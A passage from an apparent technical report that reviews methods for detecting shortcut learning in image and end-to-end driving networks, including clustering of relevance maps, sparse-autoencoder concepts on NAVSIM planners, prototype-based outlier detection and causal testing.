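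In Squares and symmetric Smiling, at least 99% of the images in the large groups belong there, but this is only slightly better than a random selection, since 98% of the class belongs in the large group. Bold watermarks make up 20% of the poor group in symmetric Smiling and only 2% of the class, so their share of that group is ten times what a random selection would give.

### Why the groups went wrong

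Delzer and Bender attribute much of the failure to the kind of cue. Background brightness is simple and fills most of the image. Gender shows in beards, hairstyles, chins and makeup, so the relevance can lie in a different place in each photograph. The poor result for the watermark surprised them, since SpRAy had found the source tag on the horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every face in CelebA Smiling carries a watermark with an opacity between 0 and 1. The labels divide this range at 0.5, so two nearly identical watermarks can count as different groups, and clustering a network's maps is unlikely to reproduce this boundary exactly.

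The networks may also have relied on gender less than on the other cues, which would leave less of a shortcut to find. Their accuracy for the worst combination was about 40% in both Blond versions. Weaker reliance can't explain the result for asymmetric Smiling. Accuracy for the worst combination there was 1.0%, so the network depended on the watermark almost completely, yet SpRAy still found no usable groups.

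Another possible cause is the small number of exceptions, since ten varied images may have too little in common to form a group. However, larger groups alone don't solve the problem if the cue is hard to separate. SpRAy recovered only 56% and 81% of the rare groups in Follicles, which have more than a hundred images each. In asymmetric Camelyon17, it found nine of the ten exceptions, but in the class that the two hospitals shared equally, it put only about two thirds of the images in the right group, compared with half by guessing.

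Accidental patterns drew the clustering away from the planted cue in two datasets. Some Camelyon17 images have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all of these fell in one class by chance. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond it often grouped photographs by background colour. These results count as failures in the study, but an examiner looking for any shortcut might want to know about the black bar. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these patterns and did not test whether the networks relied on them. Still, the examples show that a conspicuous pattern can hide a more important one, and driving datasets contain many conspicuous patterns, such as rain on the lens or a tunnel.

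The results also depended on settings that nobody can choose in advance, most of all the network layer from which the maps came. For Squares, a layer halfway through the network separated bright from dark backgrounds well, while the second-to-last layer split the majority into fragments. For Smiling, Camelyon17 and Follicles, the last few layers usually worked best. How the maps looked to a person did not reliably predict how well they clustered. On the CelebA photographs, maps that made sense to a person often clustered badly, and on Squares, rather poor-looking maps often clustered well. Delzer and Bender conclude that maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person can read them.

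Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. Of the four algorithms tried on the numbers from the eigenvectors, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points and treats isolated points as noise, occasionally gave an acceptable result. The figures in the table come from groups that a person outlined on two-dimensional plots of the images. The plotting method also mattered. UMAP, which places similar items close together, tended to split the majority into several separate groups, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect.

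Delzer and Bender did all of this tuning knowing which cue they were looking for and with a label for every image, so they could recognise a good plot and discard a bad one. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. The engineers with the city model would see a different plot for each layer and setting, and they would have no way of knowing when to stop. The 58 recovered images out of 120 therefore reflect what SpRAy can do with help more than what it would do in a blind search.

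The experiment was also limited to one small network architecture, one planted cue per dataset and two classes. It never varied the number of images while keeping the share of exceptions at 2%. A fleet could supply thousands of exceptions at that share, and they might form a clearer group than ten do.

### What wrong groups do to a repair

Engineers usually want the groups in order to repair the model, and the study shows how much errors in the groups affect the repair. One repair method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the cue, so it needs labels showing which images contain the cue. In symmetric Smiling, it raised the average accuracy over the four combinations from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. On Follicles, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

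These differences are noisy. In most versions, the validation data contained only two images from each rare group, so the choice of settings was partly luck. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no groups, did best overall. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions, and raised it from 76.2% to 87.2% on asymmetric Blond, where SpRAy had found nothing usable. It had no effect on the average on asymmetric Camelyon17, for reasons Delzer and Bender could not determine. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data. For a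 driving model, the equivalent would be a planner that already drives correctly, or a person who judges thousands of altered scenes.

### Grouping only the failures

A manufacturer usually has a list of frames in which its network gave a wrong answer, and it could cluster those instead of all frames. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed a method for this, called HUDD, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). They worked with IEE, a supplier of sensing systems for cars, on networks that detect, for example, where a driver is looking or whether their eyes are closed.

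HUDD computes an LRP map for every failure at every internal layer of the network. Within each layer, it rescales the relevance scores to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest scores across all the maps. The distance between two failures is the Euclidean distance between their maps. Each failure starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters.

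To decide where to stop merging and which layer to use, HUDD scores each set of clusters:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j\,\frac{n_j}{n}$$

Here *K* is the number of clusters, *d*ⱼ is the average distance between two failures in cluster *j*, and *n*ⱼ/*n* is that cluster's share of all failures. Suppose a layer gives two clusters, with average distances of 2 and 5. If the tighter cluster holds 80 of 100 failures, the score is (2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2)/2 = 1.3. If it holds only 20, the score is 2.2. Large clusters of dissimilar maps therefore raise a layer's score substantially. HUDD picks the number of clusters beyond which the score hardly falls, then takes the layer with the lowest score.

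The formula doesn't correct for the size of a layer. In AlexNet, the architecture of most of the networks in the study, one layer's map has 43,264 entries and another's has 4,096. If entries typically differ by the same amount in both layers, distances in the larger layer are 3.25 times as large. The rule may therefore tend to select small layers for reasons unrelated to the cause of the failures.

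One of the networks marks 27 points on a face. Like a driving model that plans a trajectory, it has many outputs and no single score to explain. Fahmy and colleagues explained whichever point was furthest from its correct position and clustered each part of the face separately. Engineers could likewise explain the point on a planned trajectory that is furthest from a reference path, but they would need a reference path they can trust.

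Across six networks, HUDD grouped each network's 506 to 5,371 failures into 14 to 71 clusters. An engineer is meant to look at about five images from each cluster and work out what they have in common. A later user study by the same research group found that five random images were enough, but this depends on how pure the clusters are. In SpRAy's group of 30 unsmiling faces, only six of which belonged there, five random images would include no correct case 30% of the time and exactly one 45% of the time.

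Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters for three networks against the settings of the simulator that generated the images. A cluster passed if, for some setting that engineers had already listed as risky, its images varied at most half as much as all failures did and their average lay near a risky value. For gaze direction, for example, the risky values are the angles where one category ends and the next begins. For gaze detection, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 8 of 14 for drowsiness detection and 15 of 17 for head pose.

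Both head-pose clusters that failed contained faces with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Nobody had listed teeth as a risk, so clustering revealed an unexpected cause. However, the check started from the clusters and looked for a plausible cause for each, so it could not detect a cause that had formed no cluster.

HUDD also uses its clusters to choose new training images. Retraining on these images gave accuracies 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the better of two methods that added the same number of images without selecting them by cluster. This small advantage suggests that the clusters contain useful information.

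### Grouping without maps, and turning groups into conditions

The same research group later built SAFE, which doesn't look inside the failing network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how SAFE passes each failure image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. SAFE compresses VGG-16's numerical description of each image to 100 numbers, then clusters the images with DBSCAN, so each cluster contains images that look alike. If the city model failed at several junctions in the rain, SAFE might group those frames together, but the cluster wouldn't show whether the model had relied on the wet road, the car ahead or something else.

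A third method, SEDE, tries to express each of HUDD's clusters of real images as a set of conditions. For each cluster, an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies a simulator's settings and keeps the variants that bring the simulated images closer to the cluster. A rule-learning program then looks for ranges of settings that characterise the simulated images. For a driving model, the resulting rule might be "sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and car ahead closer than 15 metres". Such a rule would be easy to compare with an ODD specification, but it can only include conditions for which the simulator has a setting. The head-pose simulator had settings for the camera, the lamp and the position of the head, but apparently none for teeth.

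### Ninety-nine ways to group the same failures

HUDD and SAFE differ in several choices at once, so Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 combinations. Each combined one of 11 ways to describe a failure, one of three options for compressing that description, and one of three clustering algorithms. Two of the descriptions used LRP maps, either at the input or at the layer HUDD selects. One used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The other eight used one of four networks trained on photographs, with or without further training on images from the task.

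They tested the combinations on six networks for cars. Four monitor the inside of the car and detect gaze, drowsiness, head pose or an unattended child. The other two use a dashboard camera, one to predict the steering angle and one to locate other cars.

To know the true causes, they took images that the networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed. They used nine alterations: noise, blur, darkness, wrong scaling, a hand in front of the face, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses, and an unfamiliar object on the rear seat. They applied four to eight of these to each network's images, for 29 causes in all, with 20 to 90 images per cause. They also added an equal number of ordinary failures for each network.

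A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. A cause counts as covered if at least one cluster consists of it to 90% or more. The best results all came from compressing the descriptions with UMAP and clustering them with DBSCAN:

| Description of each failure | Average purity | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 94.9% | 93.3% |
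| VGG-16, trained on photographs | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3, trained on photographs | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception, trained on photographs | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| LRP maps at HUDD's chosen layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| LRP maps at the input | 60.4% | 65.0% |

These figures are not enough to rule out clustering attribution maps, because the choice of causes favoured the alternative. Noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling affect the whole image, and all six networks received them, so they make up 24 of the 29 causes. A network trained on photographs can easily tell a dark image from a blurred one, but an LRP map shows where the relevance lies, and darkness has no particular location. Attaoui and colleagues give this explanation. A source tag or a car ahead does have a location, but five causes of this kind are too few to show which description works better for them.

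The study's figures for the maps also conflict. For the combination with HUDD's layer, the detailed results list purities of 59% to 70% on the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, but a summary table gives an average of 99% for the same three. On failures that nobody had planted, the researchers report a purity of 92% for this combination, the highest of all 99 combinations, compared with 87% for VGG-16. VGG-16 covered all the known causes of those failures, and HUDD's maps covered 91%, so the comparison is much less one-sided than the table suggests.

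Results for maps also varied widely by task. When maps at the input were reduced with UMAP and clustered with DBSCAN, the clusters covered all four causes for the steering network but none for the network that locates cars.

Further training on images from the task made the descriptions worse. Those images didn't contain the planted causes, and Attaoui and colleagues suspect that the networks forgot general features that would have revealed those causes. Engineers who adapt a clustering method to familiar driving data may likewise make it less sensitive to things that the data don't contain.

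Automatic clustering worked here, although it had failed in nearly all of Delzer and Bender's tests, probably in part because the causes were similarly common, each making up 11% to 20% of the failures for a given network. Attaoui and colleagues then varied the proportions at random. With VGG-16, coverage was 100% for causes of more than 18% of the failures and 85% for rarer ones. With K-means, an algorithm that assigns every image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, coverage of the rarer causes fell to between 34% and 51%. No combination did well on causes of less than 5% of the failures, and SpRAy also struggled with groups this small, at 2%.

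High coverage increases reading time. The VGG-16 combination produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. Combinations with K-means produced 18 to 24 clusters and covered 52% to 69% of the causes. An engineer can quickly recognise six clusters that all show blurred images, but six that all show a car ahead at a junction would be harder, because the engineer would have to work out whether they represent one strategy or several.

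### Shortcuts that have not caused an error

Clustering failures has a clear advantage when a shortcut has already caused some of them. In the city model's tuning drives, the car ahead and the traffic light disagree in about 36 of 7,200 junction frames, or 0.5%. If the model fails in 180 tuning frames, including all 36 of these, they make up 20% of the failures. Attaoui and colleagues' best combinations covered nearly all planted causes at that share of failures.

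But if every car ahead had obeyed every light, the model would have used the shortcut just as often without failing. HUDD and SAFE would have had no failures to group, and SEDE would have had no cluster to turn into conditions.

Planted failures also differ from planted shortcuts. A network that misreads a blurred image has lost information it needed, but it may never have relied on an invalid cue. None of the nine alterations made a network right for the wrong reason, as Delzer and Bender's cues did. The high scores in the 99-way comparison are therefore evidence about how well clustering sorts visible causes of failure, not about whether it finds shortcuts.

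The engineers could apply the same pipelines to all frames instead of only the failures. Frames with the known cause would then make up 0.5% of the set rather than 20%, and descriptions based on an image's appearance would mostly sort the frames by weather and road type.

### When nobody knows the cue

An examiner of a driving model rarely knows which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artefacts in training images and made sure the resulting models relied on them. They then examined whether a user who did not know about the artefact could detect this reliance using each of three types of explanation: attribution maps, measures of sensitivity to human-defined concepts, and rankings of the training images that had most influenced an output.

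The explanations were ineffective for this purpose, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also falsely indicated that models relied on an artefact when they did not. Like the noise and darkness in Attaoui and colleagues' tests, a blurred background is difficult for maps to show because it is not confined to one spot in the image.

That study examined explanations as a user would read them, without clustering them first. Clustering could help, because a pattern too faint to notice in one map may stand out when two hundred maps share it. It could also make false alarms more convincing, because a group of maps that all highlight the same harmless object looks like a discovery. Delzer and Bender's experience gives little reason to expect that clustering removes the need to know the cue.

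The engineers can measure this for their own model and analysts. They could continue training a copy of the city model on recordings with a planted cue, such as a faint grey square in the corner of many frames in which the driver brakes. They would first check that removing the square from some test frames changes the copy's plan. Then they would give the maps to analysts who don't know what the cue is, or whether there is one. They should also include copies with no planted cue, so that they can count false alarms.

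The score should count shortcuts found, not frames sorted correctly. If a group of 30 images contains six of the ten watermarked faces, the recovery rate for images is 60%, but the examiner either notices the watermark or doesn't. If analysts find 15 of 20 planted shortcuts, the detection rate is 75% for shortcuts of that kind. Any later bound on undetected shortcuts requires a rate like this.

The result depends largely on which cues the engineers plant. A grey square is about as easy to find as the source tag in the horse photographs, so analysts may find it nearly every time. That would be weak evidence that they could find a cue involving the car ahead. The engineers would also need to plant cues made of ordinary traffic, for example by selecting recordings in which vans brake early and cars don't. These cues are much harder to plant without changing other things about the driving.

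## Grouping by internal concept in end-to-end driving models

Clustering frames by the relevance of internal units avoids two weaknesses of pixel maps, which separate frames that share a moving cue and barely show the influence of low sun or a wet road. The groups are easier to interpret if the analysis uses concepts, which are directions or units that each respond to a recognisable pattern. The engineers with the city model could then group frames by how much each concept contributed to the output.

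### Splitting activations into units

A network's own units are poor candidates for concepts, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E(x)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz$$

Here *x* is the list of activations in the chosen layer. The encoder *E* turns it into one number per unit of the autoencoder, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to 0, which gives *z*. Each column of *D* is one unit's direction, and the reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these directions weighted by *z*. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to minimize the average squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, and leaves the driving model unchanged. This requires no labels, so the autoencoder could in principle learn a concept that nobody had thought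 of.

Suppose the activations in one frame are 3 times a "car ahead" direction, plus 1 times a "red light" direction, plus 0.2 times a direction for a particular advertisement. With *k* = 2, an autoencoder that has learned all three directions keeps the first two and drops the third, which becomes part of the reconstruction error. The advertisement direction is still present in the driving model's activations and may affect how it drives.

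Some units never activate on any input. To minimize these dead units, Motzkus and Bernhard add a term to the training loss that raises the values of long-inactive units before the top-*k* selection, so that they may be selected again.

### Tracing one unit back to the image

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives every internal unit a relevance score as it works back to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends the method so that analysts can follow one unit at a time. They pause the backward pass at a hidden layer, set the relevance of every other unit in that layer to 0, and continue to the pixels.

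In the earlier braking example, the car unit had a relevance of 6 and the sign unit had 2. If the analyst keeps only the car unit's relevance, the resulting map shows where in the image the evidence for the car is. A second map does the same for the sign, and the two maps add up to the ordinary map.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a unit responds to by collecting the images in which it had the highest relevance. Researchers more commonly collect the images with the highest activation, but a unit can respond strongly without affecting the output. In one bird photograph, the ordinary map highlighted mostly the head and didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. The separate maps for each concept showed that the plumage's dotted texture was the most relevant concept.

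For grouping, each frame becomes a list of unit relevances, which stays much the same wherever in the image the car ahead appears.

### Two planners on NAVSIM

On the NAVSIM benchmark, Motzkus and Bernhard applied both techniques to GTRS and iPAD, two planners that score candidate trajectories. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each sub-score, such as the one for traffic lights. iPAD refines a set of proposals over several rounds and predicts one overall score for each proposal.

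The autoencoder sits directly before the scoring heads, where the planner has combined the camera images, the car's motion and the route command. Each candidate trajectory has its own list of activations there, so a single frame has as many descriptions as it has candidates. Grouping frames requires choosing one description for each frame, usually the one for the trajectory the planner selected.

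They trained twelve versions for GTRS and inserted each into the planner, so the heads received the reconstruction instead of the original activations. The table shows five. EPDMS is NAVSIM's overall driving score, which was 0.524 for the original planner. The motion correlation is the average strength of the matches between the car's speed, acceleration and route command and the single unit that best matches each.

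| Type | Units | *k* | Dead units | Variance explained | Motion correlation | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| Top-*k* (chosen version) | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| Top-*k* | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.760 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.785 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.532 | 0.151 |

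Matryoshka autoencoders train nested subsets of units, so that the first units hold general features and later ones add detail. Archetypal autoencoders require every direction to be a weighted average of recorded activations.

The share of variance an autoencoder explains is a poor predictor of its effect on driving. The smallest version in the table explains 98.1% of the variance but lowers the planner's score by a fifth, while a version that explains 99.2% raises the score above the original. The planner's performance therefore depends on what the autoencoder loses or distorts in the last percent or two.

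### Naming the units

Motzkus and Bernhard named each unit by looking at the scenes that activated it most or in which it had the most relevance. They checked these guesses against maps from concept relevance propagation. They also removed individual cameras or motion values to see which units changed.

To save labour, they also clustered the units by how similarly they activated across the dataset. One cluster covered intersections and lane markings, another following other road users, and another straight roads. Several units responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Clustering the units produces a shorter vocabulary for describing frames, but it doesn't show how many frames share a strategy, because the frames themselves aren't grouped.

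Activation and relevance must be distinguished, as one scene shows. A unit that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active because the road had a left turn, but its relevance for the selected trajectory was negative because the planned path went straight. Grouping by activation would sort this frame by what the scene contained, and grouping by relevance by what counted for or against the plan.

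Gagvani and colleagues clustered the units of their single-camera planner in a similar way and found four groups, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 units. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy, and the two groups for driving straight differed in speed. The model receives the route command and its own past motion as inputs, which makes both findings less impressive. The clustering also left out units that activated very rarely, where a rare shortcut would most likely be found.

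### The car ahead and the traffic light

To link units to the heads of GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated every unit's influence from gradients, which is fast but approximate. For the most promising units, they then replaced the activation with its average over the dataset and measured how far each head's output moved:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z)-f_h\big(z^{(i\leftarrow\bar z_i)}\big)\big|\Big]$$

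Here *f*ₕ is the output of head *h*, and the second term is the same output with unit *i* set to its average. A link was kept if it exceeded a chosen fraction of the strongest link to the same head.

The "car ahead" units influenced all the heads, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to correlation in the data, since a close car ahead often means a junction or a queue at a light. The engineer suspected something very similar in the city model, and this finding comes from a real planner.

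It is still weaker than a confirmed case. The measurement used only the ten scenes that activated each unit most, so it doesn't show prevalence. The threshold is relative, so if the comparison covers only the selected units, every head will keep at least one link, however weak. The experiment also changed an internal value rather than the scene, and measured a score rather than the plan. GTRS's average traffic-light score was 0.9987 out of 1, so this habit led to a recorded violation in hardly any NAVSIM scenes.

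The links also depended on which candidate trajectory was being explained. The "car ahead" units had a moderate influence on the collision heads for selected trajectories, which normally avoid that car, and a much stronger influence for trajectories likely to hit it. An examiner who explains only the selected trajectories may therefore underestimate how much a concept contributes to rejecting the others.

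Heads that check a rule are also difficult to explain with attribution methods. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no violation, which includes every scene without a traffic light. A high score therefore reflects missing evidence of a violation, but attribution methods can only highlight something present in the image. If the current heads were used to explain a dataset of mostly compliant driving, most of the maps would have nothing to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring scenes instead. For future planners, they suggest heads that score violations, with the sign reversed afterwards.

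The same study found that removing iPAD's rear camera did not change the activation of any unit, and that the output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. The researchers suspect that training on NAVSIM never made the rear view necessary, and that other planners trained on it may ignore theirs too. An ignored rear camera would matter more than most suspicious clusters for a claim about an ODD with motorway lane changes, where cars approach quickly from behind. Clustering relevance would not have revealed the problem, because an unused camera has zero relevance in every frame.

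### Removing three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three units of the chosen autoencoder to 0 in every scene. One had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two correlated closely with the first.

| NAVSIM score | With autoencoder | After removing three units |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
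| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, to 0.069 above that of the planner without an autoencoder, but the car made 16% less progress. In the example scenes, the planner replaces risky, fast trajectories with slower ones that stay in the lane.

This shows that the three units together affect driving, but not that the researchers removed a shortcut. They chose the units for their effect on the scores and did not say what the units respond to. Inserting the 1,024-unit autoencoder had already raised the score by 0.028 without removing anything, so disturbing these activations can by itself improve the score. Repeating the removal with many random sets of three units would show how unusual a gain of 0.096 is.

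### How much of the model the units describe

A claim about the whole dataset requires units that cover everything the model relies on, and they fall short in several ways. One is that Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every unit a clear meaning. An examiner who has named 200 of 256 units can tell which named concepts influenced the model's output on each frame, but the model could still be using a shortcut encoded in any of the other 56.

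Naming the units takes longer with a larger dictionary. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 units on Wayformer, a network that predicts where a road user will go from a map and a list of objects. After training, 26,999 units were active. At five minutes each, naming them would take 2,250 hours, compared with 21 hours for 256 units. Some units remained ambiguous even after inspection, but others had a clear meaning. For example, increasing one unit associated with left turns made the predictions swing to the left regardless of the scene.

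A small dictionary has the opposite problem. With 64 of 256 units active at a time, the average unit is active for a quarter of all inputs, so a cue that matters in one frame in a thousand probably shares its units with more common patterns.

The autoencoder may also leave out the cue altogether. Suppose a cue shifts the activations by as much as they typically deviate from their mean, but only in 0.1% of frames. It then accounts for about 0.1% of the total variance. An autoencoder that explains 99.5% of the variance could miss this cue completely, and the cue would make up only about a fifth of the unexplained variance.

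In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the units match recognisable objects, which is a separate question from how well they reconstruct. They used three models that combine scene prediction with planning. For each of four object types (cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights), they picked the unit that best located the object on one set of drives and scored it on others. The score, F1, is 1 if the unit's response covers exactly the object's area and 0 if the two don't overlap.

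Ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.24. The best method in this test, which lets a unit span several directions and neighbouring image regions, averaged 0.35, but it scored 0.67 on roads and only about 0.24 on average across the other three kinds of object. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the ordinary one but located objects better, at 0.34. These scores may be too pessimistic for driving, because a unit could reliably signal a car ahead without covering its outline, and because software generated the reference labels.

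Tao and colleagues also avoided a simulated collision in each of two selected scenes by editing one group of directions. The edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations, so they are weak evidence of what those directions do in normal driving.

Once the autoencoder is trained, an examiner has to decide whether to keep it in the planner or run it alongside. If it stays in the planner, the explanations describe a changed planner. Inserting it into Wayformer moved the most likely predicted path by 26 centimetres on average, compared with an average prediction error of 135 centimetres. That may be tolerable for research, but a claim about the released vehicle would need new evidence for the changed version. Running the autoencoder alongside the original planner leaves the driving unchanged, but the examiner has to report the reconstruction error as a part of the planner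 that the units don't explain.

Vision-language-action models process images and text, and can write out their reasoning as well as produce a trajectory. Frames could be grouped by these written reasons, without a separate naming step. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) removed the written reasons from two such models while keeping the images and past motion, and the predicted trajectories remained close to the recorded ones. Groups based on the written reasons could therefore have little to do with what determined the plan.

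Looking inside these models is also harder. *What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects from the camera images given to one such model, Alpamayo 1, and found that erasing large vehicles changed its trajectory the most. Two measures borrowed from language-model research showed what changed inside the model between the original and edited images, but could not identify the computations responsible. The paper concludes that interpretability tools designed for this kind of model are missing.

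### Units that recognise a recording

Many NAVSIM scenes come from the same drive or the same place, so an autoencoder trained on them can reduce its error by devoting a unit to one recording. In the Wayformer study, one of the few units shown in detail appeared to respond to a single scenario. Such a unit can look like a convincing concept because its ten most activating scenes resemble each other.

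Motzkus and Bernhard built a check for this into their choice of autoencoder. They trained simple models to read the route command, the car's motion and the identity of the recording from the units, then combined the results:

$$S=0.5\,F_{\text{command}}+0.5\,R^2_{\text{motion}}-0.2\,\max(0,\;a_{\text{recording}}-a_{\text{chance}})$$

*F* and *R*² measure how well the units predict the command and the motion in drives held out from training, and *a* is the accuracy in identifying the recording. The chosen version scored 0.910. Since *F* and *R*² cannot exceed 1, the units could still identify the recording up to 45 percentage points more often than chance at that score, so a good score limits memorisation only loosely.

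The archetypal version scored 0.444, and the researchers suspect that it memorised scenarios. The penalty can account for at most 0.2 of its shortfall. The rest arose because its units predicted the car's motion and route poorly in unfamiliar drives. Memorisation would explain those poor predictions, but so could the version's bad reconstruction.

A more direct check looks at each unit separately. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies robot control, records the share of episodes in which a unit activates, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it responds. It uses these figures to classify units as memorised or general. The engineers could do the same with their 100 tuning drives, counting the drives in which each unit activates as they would count the drives in a SpRAy group. They should also count places, because a unit that recognises one building could activate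 in 20 drives along the same street.

Discarding the memorised units would be a mistake, because a unit that responds to a particular building may be the only evidence that the planner is using a shortcut, recognising the building and recalling the right speed for that street. But the memorisation may also have arisen in the autoencoder, while the planner treats the street like any other. Training a second autoencoder without drives from that street helps distinguish these cases. If a unit for the building appears only when the autoencoder's training data include the street, the autoencoder is the more likely source.

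### Frames unlike any known strategy

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group the frames themselves by concept. Their method, PCX, takes the list ν of concept relevances for each image in a class and models these lists as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Each cluster *i* is a typical strategy, or prototype. Its centre μᵢ is the usual relevance of each concept, Σᵢ describes how the relevances vary together, and λᵢ is the cluster's share of the images. A new image gets a likelihood under this mixture. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual.

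Suppose that in a typical strategy at junctions, the traffic light has a relevance of 0.6 and the car ahead 0.3, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A frame with 0.3 for the light and 0.6 for the car is three standard deviations from the centre in both. Its density is *e*⁻⁹, or about 1/8,000, of the density at the centre. If no other prototype lies nearby, the method flags the frame and shows that the car counted for too much and the light for too little.

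Unlike spectral clustering, this also works for new frames. The engineers could fit the prototypes on the 100 tuning drives and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of those frames. If the 300 remaining drives were similar, it would flag about 5,400 of their 540,000 frames. A much larger number would mean that the planner uses strategies there that did not appear in the tuning drives.

Dreyer and colleagues ran two tests of how well PCX detects unusual images. For bird classifiers shown images from unrelated datasets, PCX averaged 98.0 on a scale where guessing gives 50, compared with 92.0 for the best of three established methods. On two other datasets, one of those methods did slightly better than PCX. The harder test used images of closely related classes, such as other cats, and PCX scored only 71 to 83, depending on the network. Using activations instead of relevances lowered the scores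 to between 54 and 61. Detecting an odd strategy in an ordinary street is probably closer to the harder test.

Flagging outliers misses any shortcut common enough to be typical. In the "carton" class of ImageNet, the most characteristic concept of the main prototype was a watermark. A separate group of outliers showed cats sitting in cartons, and the model used cat features as evidence for "carton". An examiner who checked only the outliers would have missed the watermark, so someone has to inspect every prototype as well.

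PCX also needs a lot of data for each prototype. With 256 concepts, Σ has 32,896 separate entries, and the 36 tuning frames in which the car ahead and the traffic light disagree are far too few to estimate them. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes unstable with few data points. The engineers could first group the 256 concepts into a dozen clusters, but this might merge the unusual concept with ordinary ones.

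In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flag frames without using concepts. They measure how widely relevance spreads across all six camera images and within each one, and how unevenly the cameras share it. Their attribution method looks for image regions that reproduce the planned trajectory when kept and change it when removed, so they don't have to reduce the trajectory to one number first.

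On three end-to-end planners, these three measures together predicted whether the planned path would hit an obstacle. A frame with a predicted collision ranked above one without in about 77% of pairs, and the result held for scenes not used to fit the prediction. Ranking frames by the number and arrangement of objects in the scene was correct in only 55% to 64% of pairs. Flagging a fifth of the frames caught 61% to 64% of the tenth with the largest trajectory errors.

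The measures describe the shape of the relevance, not its content, so a frame where the relevance falls on the car ahead can score the same as one where it falls on an advertisement of the same size. Yang and colleagues also fitted the measures to errors, but a shortcut may not cause any. Their method took 174 seconds per frame on the fastest planner, and at that speed the 180,000 tuning frames would take about a year.

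## Testing whether a group reflects a real cause

Suppose clustering gives the engineers a group of junction frames in which most of the relevance lies on the car ahead. The relevance maps alone can't show whether the city model infers the traffic light's state from that car or merely keeps its distance from it. To tell the two apart, the engineers have to change what the car ahead does, keep everything else the same and see whether the plan changes.

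### Causal confusion

Recordings alone can't settle the question, because the light influences both the car ahead and the human driver behind it. Suppose the light is green half the time and everyone obeys it. Whenever the car ahead drives on, the driver behind it drives on too, so in the recordings the probability of going, given that the car ahead goes, is 1. If someone forced the car ahead to drive on whatever the light showed, the driver behind would still stop at red. Statisticians write "do" for a forced change of this kind:

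$$P(\text{go}\mid \text{do(car goes)})=\sum_{\text{light}}P(\text{go}\mid\text{car goes, light})\,P(\text{light})=1\times0.5+0\times0.5=0.5$$

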